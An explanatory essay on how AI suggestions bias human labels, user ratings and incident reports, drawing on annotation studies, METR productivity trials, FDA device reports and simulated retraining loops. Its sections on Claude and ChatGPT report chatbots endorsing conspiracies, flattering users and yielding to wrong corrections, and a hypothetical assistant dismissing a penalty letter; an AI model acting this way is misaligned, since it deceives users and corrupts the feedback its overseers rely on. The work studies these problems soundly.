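In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much better an AI model appears to perform when the people who provide the answer key have seen its answers. They recruited 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations. The main dataset had 200 quotes from discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Annotators could choose among 20 labels, such as "Employers" for a speaker whose workplace had influenced a health decision. Five people read each quote, and a label went into the answer key if at least three chose it.

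Some annotators worked without help. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options on the form. They could reject the suggestions. The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
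|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Requiring all five people to agree lowered the overlap, but with the suggestions it was still at least three times as large as without them.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the adoption rate. If the unassisted majority was right, 60% of GPT-4's labels were wrong, but annotators who had seen the labels rejected only 13% to 19% of all the labels. By the formula for the apparent error rate, they adopted about 70% to 80% of the wrong labels.

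Schroeder and colleagues also calculated GPT-4's *F1 score*, a common measure of how well a model's labels match an answer key. It combines *precision*, the share of the model's labels that are in the key, with *recall*, the share of the key's labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect match scores 1, and a low value of either measure lowers the score. Averaged over the 20 labels, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted key and 0.79 against the key from annotators who had seen its suggestions as plain text. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, went from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions instead. For one label, about health education by community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Only the answer key differed between the two calculations.

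The annotators did not seem careless. Those given suggestions spent longer on each quote, perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions, and failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those without them. They also felt more confident in their answers. A developer who screened annotators for speed or inattention would have found little wrong.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would have learned from the conversations. With the suggestions, the majority found 19 quotes in which the speaker had based a health decision on data, compared with four without them.

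### Experts who see the AI's labels

Specialists may resist suggestions better than people recruited online. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four experts in international policy, who assigned topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another while seeing GPT-4's labels.

The experts' agreement with GPT-4 rose from 43.9% without suggestions to 71.5% with them. These figures are Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so the raw rates of agreement would be higher. Measured against the experts' labels, GPT-4's precision rose from 44.0% to 71.4% and its recall from 57.7% to 79.5%. Its F1 score therefore rose from roughly 0.50 to 0.75, similar to the increase among the New York annotators.

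The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only four experts and four interviews. One expert's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 29% without suggestions to 84% with them, while another's rose from 60% to 62%, and both labelled a different interview in each condition. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions, which gives organisations a reason to keep using them.

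An earlier stage of the experiment dealt with omissions. Two of the experts drew up a list of topics from scratch, while the other two started from a list GPT-4 had generated. The second pair mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics and added few of their own. All four experts later agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which, including policing and surveillance, were missing from GPT-4's list. If all four had started from that list, they might not have noticed that these topics were missing.

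Both experiments used older models, mainly versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Newer models would probably make fewer errors on the same tasks. But the apparent error rate also depends on the adoption rate, and neither experiment shows whether that rate rises or falls as models improve.

### When moving towards the AI is an improvement

A shift towards the model's answers is not always a mistake, especially in subjective tasks. People often disagree about whether a speaker is expressing hope or fear, and agreement among the New York annotators was only low or moderate. The F1 score of 0.47 may therefore partly reflect noise in the answer key. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other (F1 score of 0.62) better than either matched the unassisted annotators. The models may have applied the labels more consistently than people did, or they may have made the same errors.

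In at least one experiment, suggestions clearly helped. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 students to judge whether tweets supported, opposed, merely mentioned or were unrelated to government measures against Covid-19. One group worked without suggestions, and another saw suggestions from a small language model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. On 60 test tweets, students matched the experts 71% of the time without suggestions and 91% with them. Agreement among the students, measured by a version of kappa for larger groups, was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.78 with them.

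The students had good reason to follow the model's suggestions, because 97% of the suggestions matched the experts' labels. But the test tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to build the model. On tweets kept out of its training, the model was right only 68% of the time. The test therefore provides little evidence of how often the students would have accepted wrong suggestions.

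In this experiment and the one in New York, people who saw suggestions agreed more with the model and with one another. The experts had labelled the test tweets before the model existed, so Beck and colleagues could tell that the students had become more accurate. A developer with only the students' labels would have seen agreement rise without knowing whether accuracy had gone up or down.

### Incorporation bias in medicine

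Medical researchers call the same fault *incorporation bias*. They measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference diagnosis, which is supposed to show who has the disease. If the doctors who make the reference diagnosis use the test's result, the researchers are partly comparing the test with itself.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A new blood test detects 140 of them and gives false alarms for 80 healthy patients. Its *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients it detects, is 70%. Its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears, is 90%. A panel of doctors then decides who has the disease. They would diagnose every patient correctly if they hadn't seen the test results, but they have, and they follow the test in half of the 140 cases where it is wrong (60 missed cases and 80 false alarms).

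The panel therefore declares 30 of the ill patients healthy and 40 of the healthy patients ill. It diagnoses the disease in 210 people, of whom 180 had a positive test, so the test's sensitivity appears to be 86%. Its specificity appears to be 95%. The test gave the wrong result for 14% of patients but contradicts the panel for only 7%, which equals *e*(1 − α) with an error rate *e* of 14% and an adoption rate α of 0.5.

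Sometimes the test being evaluated is part of the definition of the disease. Doctors diagnose a heart attack partly from a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A study that compared troponin levels with the final diagnosis would therefore overstate the test's accuracy, however careful the doctors were.

A developer who treats user ratings as the reference makes a more extreme version of the doctors' mistake, because the doctors at least had other evidence about each patient.

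### Why more reviewers may not reveal the missing errors

If one group of reviewers misses some errors, a developer might hire more reviewers and use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors remain. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them. Later they catch some more and count how many of these carry a mark. For two reviewers who search the same answers for errors, the estimate is

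total errors = (errors A finds × errors B finds) / errors both find.

Suppose the assistant's answers contain 100 errors. Two reviewers, A and B, find 40 errors each, including 16 that both find. B has therefore found 16 of the 40 errors that A found, or 40%. If the two searched independently, B should also have found about 40% of all the errors. Since B found 40, there must be about 100.

Now suppose that half of the errors are invisible to both reviewers because both learned the subject from the assistant. Each still finds 40 errors, but out of the 50 they can see. They have 32 in common, so the estimate falls to 50.

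| | Independent reviewers | Half the errors invisible to both |
|---|---|---|
| True number of errors | 100 | 100 |
| Errors each reviewer finds | 40 | 40 |
| Errors both reviewers find | 16 | 32 |
| Estimated number of errors | 100 | 50 |
| Errors at least one reviewer finds | 64 | 48 |
| Errors that seem to remain | 36 | 2 |
| Errors that really remain | 36 | 52 |

Together, the reviewers with the blind spot find fewer errors, but the developer believes they have found nearly all the errors. A third reviewer with the same blind spot would also find about 40 of the 50 visible errors, and every pair of reviewers would again give an estimate of 50. Ten such reviewers would find nearly all 50 visible errors and none of the others. The developer's estimate would be very stable but would miss half of the errors.

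The estimate would change if one reviewer did not share the blind spot. An accountant, for example, might find 40 of the 100 errors, catching the same share of the visible errors as of the invisible ones. She would then have about 16 errors in common with either of the other reviewers, and the estimate would be about 100, the correct total.

Capture–recapture can also overestimate the number of errors. If one reviewer concentrates on arithmetic and the other on law, they may find only eight errors in common, and the formula then gives 200. A small overlap can mean that many errors remain or that the reviewers looked for different things, while a large one can mean that few remain or that both reviewers miss the same ones.

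### Why agreement fits both accuracy and copying

Developers cannot easily tell from the reports alone whether users judged independently. If all users approve an answer, it may be right, or it may be wrong in a way they all accept.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study this problem in quality control for data labels. In their example, a reviewer compares two chatbot responses and labels the longer one as better. A company then asks more reviewers, one after another, whether the label is correct, and each says yes. If the reviewers all tend to prefer longer responses, their approval might show only that the response is long. Yang and colleagues call a check *aliased* when it is equally likely to produce a given result under two explanations, such as that the response is better or that it is only longer. Repeating such a check cannot help to distinguish between the explanations.

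A simplified version of their model, with illustrative numbers, shows how much the assumption of independence matters. Suppose a label has a 50% chance of being right, and reviewers approve 80% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, each approval multiplies the odds that the label is right by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. After five approvals, the company should be 99.3% confident in the label.

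Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the reviewers share a bias in favour of this label, in which case they approve it 80% of the time even if it is wrong. If the label is right, the probability of five approvals is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If it is wrong, the probability is

0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 6.7%.

The company should then be only 83% confident that the label is right. Further approvals make almost no difference, because after five approvals a shared bias is already by far the most likely reason the label would be wrong. Even after a thousand approvals, the company's confidence should not exceed 83.3%. If it assumed the approvals were independent, it would be practically certain after ten.

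Someone had to supply the 20% from outside the approvals, and with a figure of 1% the limit would have been 99%. Yang and colleagues' method also needs starting probabilities for each kind of bias, which the company has to specify or calibrate for the task. The method can keep a company from becoming too confident, but it relies on outside knowledge of how common shared biases are.

### Scoring people by comparing them with their peers

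Another approach tries to identify the people who copied. *Peer prediction* methods score people's answers by comparing them with other people's instead of an answer key. A simple version takes how often two people agree on the same question and subtracts how often their answers match across different questions. Two people who always answer "yes" score zero, because their answers match just as often when the questions differ.

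Comparing people's answers with each other works poorly when they copy from the same AI. Their answers vary from question to question and match on each one, as the answers of two well-informed people would. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes to correct for this by collecting the AI's own answers and comparing people only within sets of questions that the AI answered the same way.

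Suppose the assistant answers "yes" to 100 questions and is wrong on 20 of them. Two people who copy it answer "yes" to all 100. They agree 100% of the time, both on the same question and across different questions, so their score is zero. Two accountants who know the law answer "yes" to the same 80 questions and "no" to the other 20. They also agree 100% of the time on the same question. But one accountant's answer to a randomly picked question matches the other's answer to a different one only about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so their score is 0.32.

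Zhang and colleagues prove that their method works under two sets of assumptions. The first is strong and covers any way of combining the AI's answers with one's own. It requires that, once the developer's sample of the AI's answers is accounted for, the answers that copiers got from an AI have almost no remaining connection with one another or with the truth. The second covers only people who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess on the rest. It requires honest people's answers to be more closely related to one another than both honest answers are to copied ones and copied answers are to one another.

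The researchers tested these assumptions on two existing datasets, one with 3,459 social media comments that people had rated for toxicity and related qualities, and one with 10,461 comparisons between chatbot responses. They had five language models answer every question three times. The strong assumption failed because two sets of answers from the same model were still correlated after the researchers had taken a third set into account, and the problem was often worse if the third set came from a different model. The weaker assumption generally held, as long as the developer's sample came from the model the copiers had used.

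Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the real annotators with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen honest annotator above a randomly chosen cheat. A useless method would do so 50% of the time. On the chatbot comparisons, the new method averaged 85% and the older ones between 65% and 70%. The older methods became much worse as the share of annotators copying GPT-4 rose towards 20%. On the toxicity ratings, the new method beat the best older one by only about two percentage points.

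The developer of a tax assistant can easily meet one of the method's conditions, because it knows which answer each user saw. The method might therefore identify people like the trusting filer, if each of them rated enough answers. But it scores people rather than answers, so it would not reveal that the answer about the deduction is wrong. It also gives people no credit for agreeing with the AI when it is right, so if all 100 answers had been correct, the accountants would have scored zero too.

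People who learned from the assistant pose a deeper problem. Zhang and colleagues assume that people's considered judgement is related to the AI's answer only through the truth. That assumption fails for the pupil, who learned her answer from the assistant. If the developer corrected the answer about the deduction, thousands of people like her would object to the new one. They would disagree with the corrected assistant and agree with one another, so the method would treat them much like the accountants who knew the law.

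### Estimating accuracy from several imperfect sources

Other methods estimate accuracy from the pattern of agreement among three or more sources, none of which has to be perfect. Suppose three people answer the same yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is "yes" for half of them. Each person is right with the same unknown probability *p*, and their errors are conditionally independent. Two of them disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If each pair disagrees on 18% of the questions, a developer who knows none of the correct answers can still work out that *p* is either 90% or 10%, and can rule out 10% given reason to think that people are right more often than not.

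This result is reliable only if the three people's errors are independent. Suppose each person is right 90% of the time, but they are as strongly correlated as the pair in the earlier table of 1,000 tax questions, so that any two of them disagree on only 8% of the questions. The same calculation then gives an accuracy of 95.8%, or an error rate of 4.2%. The true error rate is 10%, so the method misses more than half of the errors.

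The three people's answers would not reveal the mistake. If each pair disagrees on 8% of the questions, all three must agree on exactly 88%, whether or not their errors are independent. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) shows that this limitation is general. Three yes-or-no labels provide seven independent pieces of information about how often each combination of answers occurs. The model has seven unknowns: the overall share of true "yes" answers and two error rates for each source. It can therefore usually be made to fit any data, which leaves no information for testing it.

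With four sources, there are 15 pieces of information and nine unknowns, so a developer can test whether the model fits. But Egami and Shin warn that passing this test does not prove independence. Suppose thousands of people learned the same 60 false rules from the assistant and otherwise make unrelated mistakes. Their answers are then independent given what the assistant taught them. The model would fit perfectly with any number of these people, but it would recover the assistant's lessons instead of the truth.

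Egami and Shin's own method relaxes the usual assumption by allowing sources to make errors on the same cases if observable features of those cases, such as the length or difficulty of a text, explain why. This would account for errors that overlap because some questions are hard for everyone, but not for errors caused by a false belief that users share, unless the developer had data that tracked who held it.

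They tested the method on 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials, to estimate how accusations of wrongdoing by local officials affected whether a complaint was passed on to higher authorities. The method used only labels from GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, but experts had also read every complaint, which provided a benchmark. The method's 95% confidence intervals should have contained the benchmark in about 95% of repeated samples, but did so in 86%. In simulated data, where the labels were independent by design, coverage had been close to 95%.

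The shortfall suggests that the three models' errors were not fully independent, which is unsurprising because two of the models came from the same company. The correction still did far better than treating one model's labels as correct, which produced intervals that contained the benchmark in only 15% to 57% of samples, depending on the model. A method that combined AI labels with expert labels for 500 of the complaints reached 98% without assuming anything about how the models' errors were related.

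## Which user reports still carry independent information?

The penalised filer's complaint is evidence about the tax assistant's answer, but his earlier thumbs-up is not, even though he had not become more careful or learned any tax law in between. A developer who classifies users as reliable or unreliable would have to trust both reports or neither.

Suppose 1,000 salaried filers follow the assistant's answer about the deduction and all give it a thumbs-up (the figures are illustrative). As in the earlier example, the authority sends letters to 20% of people who claim wrongly and, by mistake, to 1% of people who claim rightly. One recipient in ten complains to the developer. The developer gets 1,000 approvals either way, but about 20 complaints if the answer is wrong and about one if it is right. Only the complaints help show whether the answer is right, and a developer who evaluates the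 assistant in its first few weeks won't have received any.

The letters would stop working as a check if the authority's officials used the same assistant to review tax returns, because they would accept the claim and send nothing. The check also fails if the filer doesn't believe his letter. He might show it to the assistant, be told that the authority has probably made a mistake, and complain to the authority instead.

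### Ratings before and after regret

Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude show a similar difference between users who have come to regret following its advice and users who have not. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a Claude model to find conversations with signs that the user had adopted false beliefs or had acted against their own values, then compared the share of thumbs-ups in each group with the share among all rated conversations.

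Conversations with signs of false beliefs had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. In a separate sample, such users had come to believe in conspiracies that Claude had endorsed, and some thanked it for opening their eyes. The share of thumbs-ups was much lower than average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values. Typically, a user sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to write something like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

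The people who thanked Claude are like the trusting filer, and those who regretted their messages are like the penalised filer, except that a partner's angry reply arrives much sooner than a penalty letter.

But a bad outcome doesn't always change a user's mind. Some of the people with false beliefs had lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble by acting on those beliefs, and most of these people still expressed belief rather than regret. Someone convinced that their colleagues are persecuting them can take being fired as further proof. A bad outcome leads to a complaint only if the user sees it as evidence against the advice.

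The low ratings are also partly a product of how Sharma and colleagues identified these conversations. They counted regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values, and someone who has just told a chatbot they regret something is likely to press the thumbs-down. The sample would mostly miss users who acted against their values without noticing. The result therefore shows that people report harms they recognise, but it doesn't show how often they recognise them.

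There are other reasons for caution. The model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A Claude model may also miss a false belief if it would give the same wrong answer itself. Users chose which conversations to rate. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may have been for something other than the false claim. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them, and people who enjoy long conversations about conspiracies may just give high ratings in general.

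### Events and verdicts

The penalised filer could write to the developer that the answer was wrong. He could also write that the assistant told him to claim the deduction, that he claimed it, and that he received a $400 penalty in March. The second message is more useful because it doesn't require him to understand the law. Even if he thinks the penalty is unfair, someone at the company can read the letter and look up the rule.

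A trial with software developers shows how far people's verdicts can depart from their own records. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran it at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. (Joel Becker is not the Becker who ran the network experiments.) Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after finishing they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. But according to the times they logged, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

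The same people supplied the logs and the estimate. Logging a task only requires watching the clock, whereas estimating the time AI saved requires imagining how long the task would have taken without it. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, a developer who logs the time correctly but believes that AI saved 20% must imagine that the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. That is about 49 minutes too long, and nothing corrects the error because nobody does the same task twice. The trial could reveal the mistake because random assignment made the tasks done with and without AI comparable on average.

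A user's claim that an AI saves them hours is therefore weak evidence that it does. But the trial doesn't show that using AI caused the mistake. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had not worked on the tasks, predicted time savings of 39% and 38%. The developers may have shared a widespread expectation that AI would save time and kept it, since doing the tasks changed their estimate by only four percentage points. The trial was also small, and the developers, who logged their own times, knew when they were using AI.

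### When people won't work without the AI

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. METR (2026) ran a second trial with 57 developers, including ten from the first. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger.

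The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made people less willing to take part. The time logs became less reliable too, because developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

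These results change the estimate of what AI does for developers, but not the finding that the first group misjudged its own speed. They also show how dependence can prevent researchers from discovering such a mistake, because the first trial needed people to do half their work without AI, and those who rely on it most are the least willing to do that.

In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helps them. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The answers were moderately consistent with one another, but consistent answers can all come from the same mistaken belief. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of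 the work for only two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards the explanation that they gave more accurate estimates because they knew about the first trial, though it also considers that they may have overcorrected or do different work. Apart from the first trial, METR knows of no study that compared people's own estimates with experimental results for the same people, so the current size of the gap between the two is unknown.

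### Users with another source

Users are more likely to notice an AI's error if they know something that they did not learn from it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined how people discover that a chatbot is telling them what they want to hear, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described several methods, which differ in how much they depend on the chatbot.

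Some users watched for flattery, such as praise for an ordinary question. Users can do this without outside knowledge, but they learn only about the chatbot's tone. The tax assistant could give a wrong answer about the deduction without flattering the user.

Others asked the same question in different ways and found that the chatbot contradicted itself. They could tell that its answers were unstable without knowing the right answer. The method would fail for the deduction, because the assistant gives the same wrong answer each time.

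Some users compared the AI system's replies with books, web searches or other chatbots. If a reply about tax was wrong, a book on tax law could expose the error. Another chatbot might too, unless both had learned it from the same tax guide.

Users also tested the chatbot with material they already understood. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and it supported all of them. Even someone who depends heavily on a chatbot can run this kind of test, because they know which mistakes they planted. But people can plant only mistakes they recognise. The pupil could check whether the tax assistant catches a wrong sum, but she wouldn't think to test it with its own rule about the deduction.

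Another user complained that ChatGPT always gave in when challenged, even when the user was wrong. A developer who reads such a conversation can't treat the chatbot's apology as confirmation that the user's correction was right.

Noshin and colleagues chose posts with words related to flattery and excessive agreement, so the posts come largely from people who had noticed the problem or heard about it. They show which methods people use, but not how many users never noticed the problem.

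### What users' corrections add

A user who knows something the model doesn't can help it fix an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much user feedback helps by asking models to revise faulty answers with and without it. In one part, a language model planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by reversing cause and effect, and wrote feedback explaining how to fix them. With four kinds of error, this produced 2,000 cases. The other part used 1,000 cases of negative feedback from real conversations.

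Another language model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem the feedback raised. It also compared pairs of revisions and chose the better one or declared a tie. The last column of the table covers only pairs in which the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the revision made without it had not.

| Faulty answers | Model that revised them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed version |
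|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped both models, and it didn't need to be detailed. In a smaller test with planted errors, telling the models only that something was wrong raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 89.7% and the smaller model's from 49.2% to 59.5%.

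The judge's failures may explain why earlier work found such feedback less useful. Liu, Zhang and Choi compared revisions with an automated scorer, which rated those made without feedback higher. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models are worse at judging revisions when they can't fix the problem themselves. When the larger model acted as judge, it chose the correct revision 87.7% of the time for problems it could fix alone and 72.2% of the time for problems it could fix only with feedback. A developer who uses an AI to filter user corrections may therefore discard some of those the AI most needs.

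The researchers speculate that user feedback contains information that models lack. The model that wrote the feedback on planted errors had exact information about what was wrong, so every comment was as well informed as an accountant's. That part of the experiment shows that true corrections help a model, but not how often users supply them.

The part with real conversations doesn't show this either, because a revision counted as a success if it did what the user asked. If the pupil objected to a correct answer about the deduction and the model replaced it with the wrong rule, the judge could still count the problem as solved. The judge also agreed poorly with a human check on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The researchers left out positive feedback, so their results don't cover approvals, which are usually weaker evidence than objections.

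### What users know about their own preferences

Users are most likely to know something the model doesn't when they report what they want. The trusting filer doesn't need to know tax law to be right that an explanation was too long for him. He may be mistaken about what he will want tomorrow, but nobody else is better placed to judge what length suited him today.

A thumbs-up can mix such a preference with a claim about the world. In the Reddit posts, some people with trauma or little company valued ChatGPT's affirmation, and one user defended a woman who had found it helpful during her divorce. She knows best whether the conversations comforted her. If the chatbot had also told her that her husband was a narcissist, her thumbs-up would not be evidence that he was. Sharma and colleagues found that the most common subject of potentially distorted beliefs was other people's thoughts and motives,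 which the user and Claude may both know little about.

Users' reports of what they like are also less independent if the system has shaped their preferences. Suppose the pupil used to like tax advice that cited the law. After two years with an assistant that gives short, confident answers without citations, she finds citations tedious. Her thumbs-up for a short answer accurately reports what she now likes. But it's poor evidence that the assistant's style suits people, because she came to like that style by using the assistant.

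Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about values, meaning lasting principles rather than passing preferences. In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might pressure them during a conversation, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment, or the reverse. The person would know all the relevant facts and still make a judgement that was not their own. If they then rated the conversation highly, the rating would reflect the values the AI had encouraged.

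Outside influence doesn't by itself take away users' authority over what they like, because parents, teachers and friends shape people's preferences too. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself, and ask whether it leads people to judge or act against their deeper values. This standard is reasonable but hard to apply, because a conversation rarely reveals what those values are. Regret suggests that something went wrong, but a person who feels none may be content or may not have noticed the change.

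Comparing the pupil with new users wouldn't show whether the assistant had changed her taste either. If long-term users liked short answers more than newcomers did, the assistant might have changed their taste, or people who disliked its style might have left. A developer can still rely on the pupil's ratings when deciding how to answer her next question, but they are much weaker evidence that the assistant has served her well over two years.

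### Incidents that nobody reports

Reports of harm depend less on users' opinions than ratings do, but someone has to notice the harm before reporting it. Medicine has long collected such reports. In the United States, medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices, and patients and doctors can also send reports.

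In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's database for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% concerned fewer than five devices. The corresponding share for devices without AI was about 85%. Most of the AI reports were about a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app.

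These two products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the products' manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Errors in these products may also be easier to notice, since a second laboratory test or another glucose meter can contradict a wrong result.

Many of the reports lack the details that would make them useful as records of events. The date of the event is missing from 32% of them and the reporter's occupation from 30%. The database lists two deaths, but according to the reports, neither was related to the device.

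Some faults appear only as a higher error rate across many cases, not as single events. An AI may work well on the patients whose data trained it and worse on patients elsewhere. Suppose it misses 10% of tumours in one hospital and 15% in another. A doctor in the second hospital, who sees patients one at a time, can't tell that the rate is too high. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's definition of a malfunction fits this kind of problem poorly.

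People also fail to report harm they notice. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a review of such reports, lists several reasons: people don't connect the harm with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where reporting is unusual. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* concludes that, because of under-reporting, the FDA's database can't be used to calculate how common any kind of event is.

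Recalls give some idea of what the reports miss. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Ren, Zheng and colleagues examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched the FDA's reports and manufacturers' safety notices issued in 18 European countries.

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| In at least one database | 77 | 21 (27%) |
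| In neither database | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

A device with an entry was about ten times as likely to have been recalled as one without. But just over half of the recalled devices had no entry in either database, so someone must have learned of their problems in another way, or from reports that the search missed. A manufacturer may also issue a safety notice as part of a recall, which makes the databases look more useful here than they would be as an early warning.

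When an AI misses a disease, the error is especially easy to overlook. Babic and colleagues describe a patient who had a negative result from an AI heart analysis and later developed serious chest pain, which led to a CT scan. Without the pain, doctors might have had no reason to look again.

User reports can mislead a manufacturer because doctors discover a larger share of false alarms than of missed diseases. Suppose an AI misses 100 tumours and raises 100 false alarms. Doctors follow up each alarm with a biopsy and discover 90 of the false ones within days. Only 30 of the patients with missed tumours return with symptoms that year, and doctors re-examine the first scan for only 10 of them. If clinics report a tenth of the errors they find, the manufacturer receives nine reports of false alarms and one of a missed tumour. It might then adjust the AI to raise fewer alarms, which would cause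 the AI to miss more tumours.

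## What happens when the reports train the next model?

The manufacturer in the last example changed one product in response to misleading reports. Developers of AI systems often update a model many times, and each version influences the users whose reports help to train the next. Repeated updates may then remove the errors that users report but leave the ones they accept.

### A simple retraining loop

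Suppose the tax assistant's users accept a share α of its errors and report the rest. Each update fixes every reported error, leaves the accepted ones in place and adds new errors on a share η of all questions. The true error rate then follows the rule

next error rate = α × current error rate + η.

Take an assistant that is wrong on 20% of questions, with α at 0.5 and η at 2% (all figures for this loop are illustrative). Users report half of the errors, so 10% of the questions still have wrong answers after the fixes, and the new errors bring the total to 12%. The next two updates bring it to 8% and then 6%. It stops falling when each update adds as many errors as it fixes. Setting both error rates in the rule to the same value gives

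long-run true error rate = η / (1 − α).

A developer who relies on reports sees only a fraction 1 − α of these errors. The apparent error rate therefore settles at η, regardless of the adoption rate.

| Adoption rate α | Long-run true error rate | Long-run apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 2% |

The last assistant in the table is wrong ten times as often as the first, but all three look equally good to their developers. In the long run, users report errors as fast as updates add them, so the apparent rate measures only how many errors each update adds.

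With high adoption, the errors build up slowly. At an adoption rate of 0.9, an assistant that starts with a true error rate of 2% reaches about 14% after ten updates. Its apparent error rate rises from 0.2% to 1.4% over the same period. The developer would notice some increase but would still underestimate the error rate by a factor of ten.

This description of the loop assumes that every report is right, that every fix works and that users are equally likely to accept any error. The last assumption matters most, because updates remove the errors that users notice while the others accumulate. Suppose half of the new errors are obvious and users accept none of them, while the other half are subtle and users accept 90%. Obvious errors would settle at 1% of questions and subtle ones at 10%, for a total of 11%, but the apparent rate would still be 2%. A developer who tested users on a batch of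 new errors would measure an adoption rate of 45% and expect a long-run error rate of only about 3.6%. Errors that nobody reports, like the one about the deduction, would keep increasing with every update that added more of them.

The adoption rate may also depend on the assistant's reputation. Suppose the developer cuts the rate of new errors from 2% to 1%. The apparent error rate eventually halves too, and users who hear about it check fewer answers. If their adoption rate rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the true error rate stays at 20%. If it rises to 0.97, the true error rate rises to 33% despite the developer's improvement.

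Training on approvals can spread errors as well as preserve them. Thumbs-ups for the wrong answer about the deduction may teach the next model to give similar answers about related deductions. If each accepted error produces another one 5% of the time, an assistant with an adoption rate of 0.9 ends up wrong on 36% of questions instead of 20%.

Training on user reports can even undo a correction. The error about the deduction may return if the developer fixes the answer but then trains the model on objections from users who, like the pupil, learned the old rule.

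### Doctors who follow a model's predictions

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a similar loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using the records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, roughly 10% of whom died. They trained models to predict which patients would die. They were concerned that if a model wrongly predicted a death, doctors might believe it and switch the patient to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure. The patient would then die, and the prediction would look correct in the hospital's records.

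This is worse than a thumbs-up for a wrong answer. The prediction caused the outcome it predicted, so nobody who reads the records later can find the mistake.

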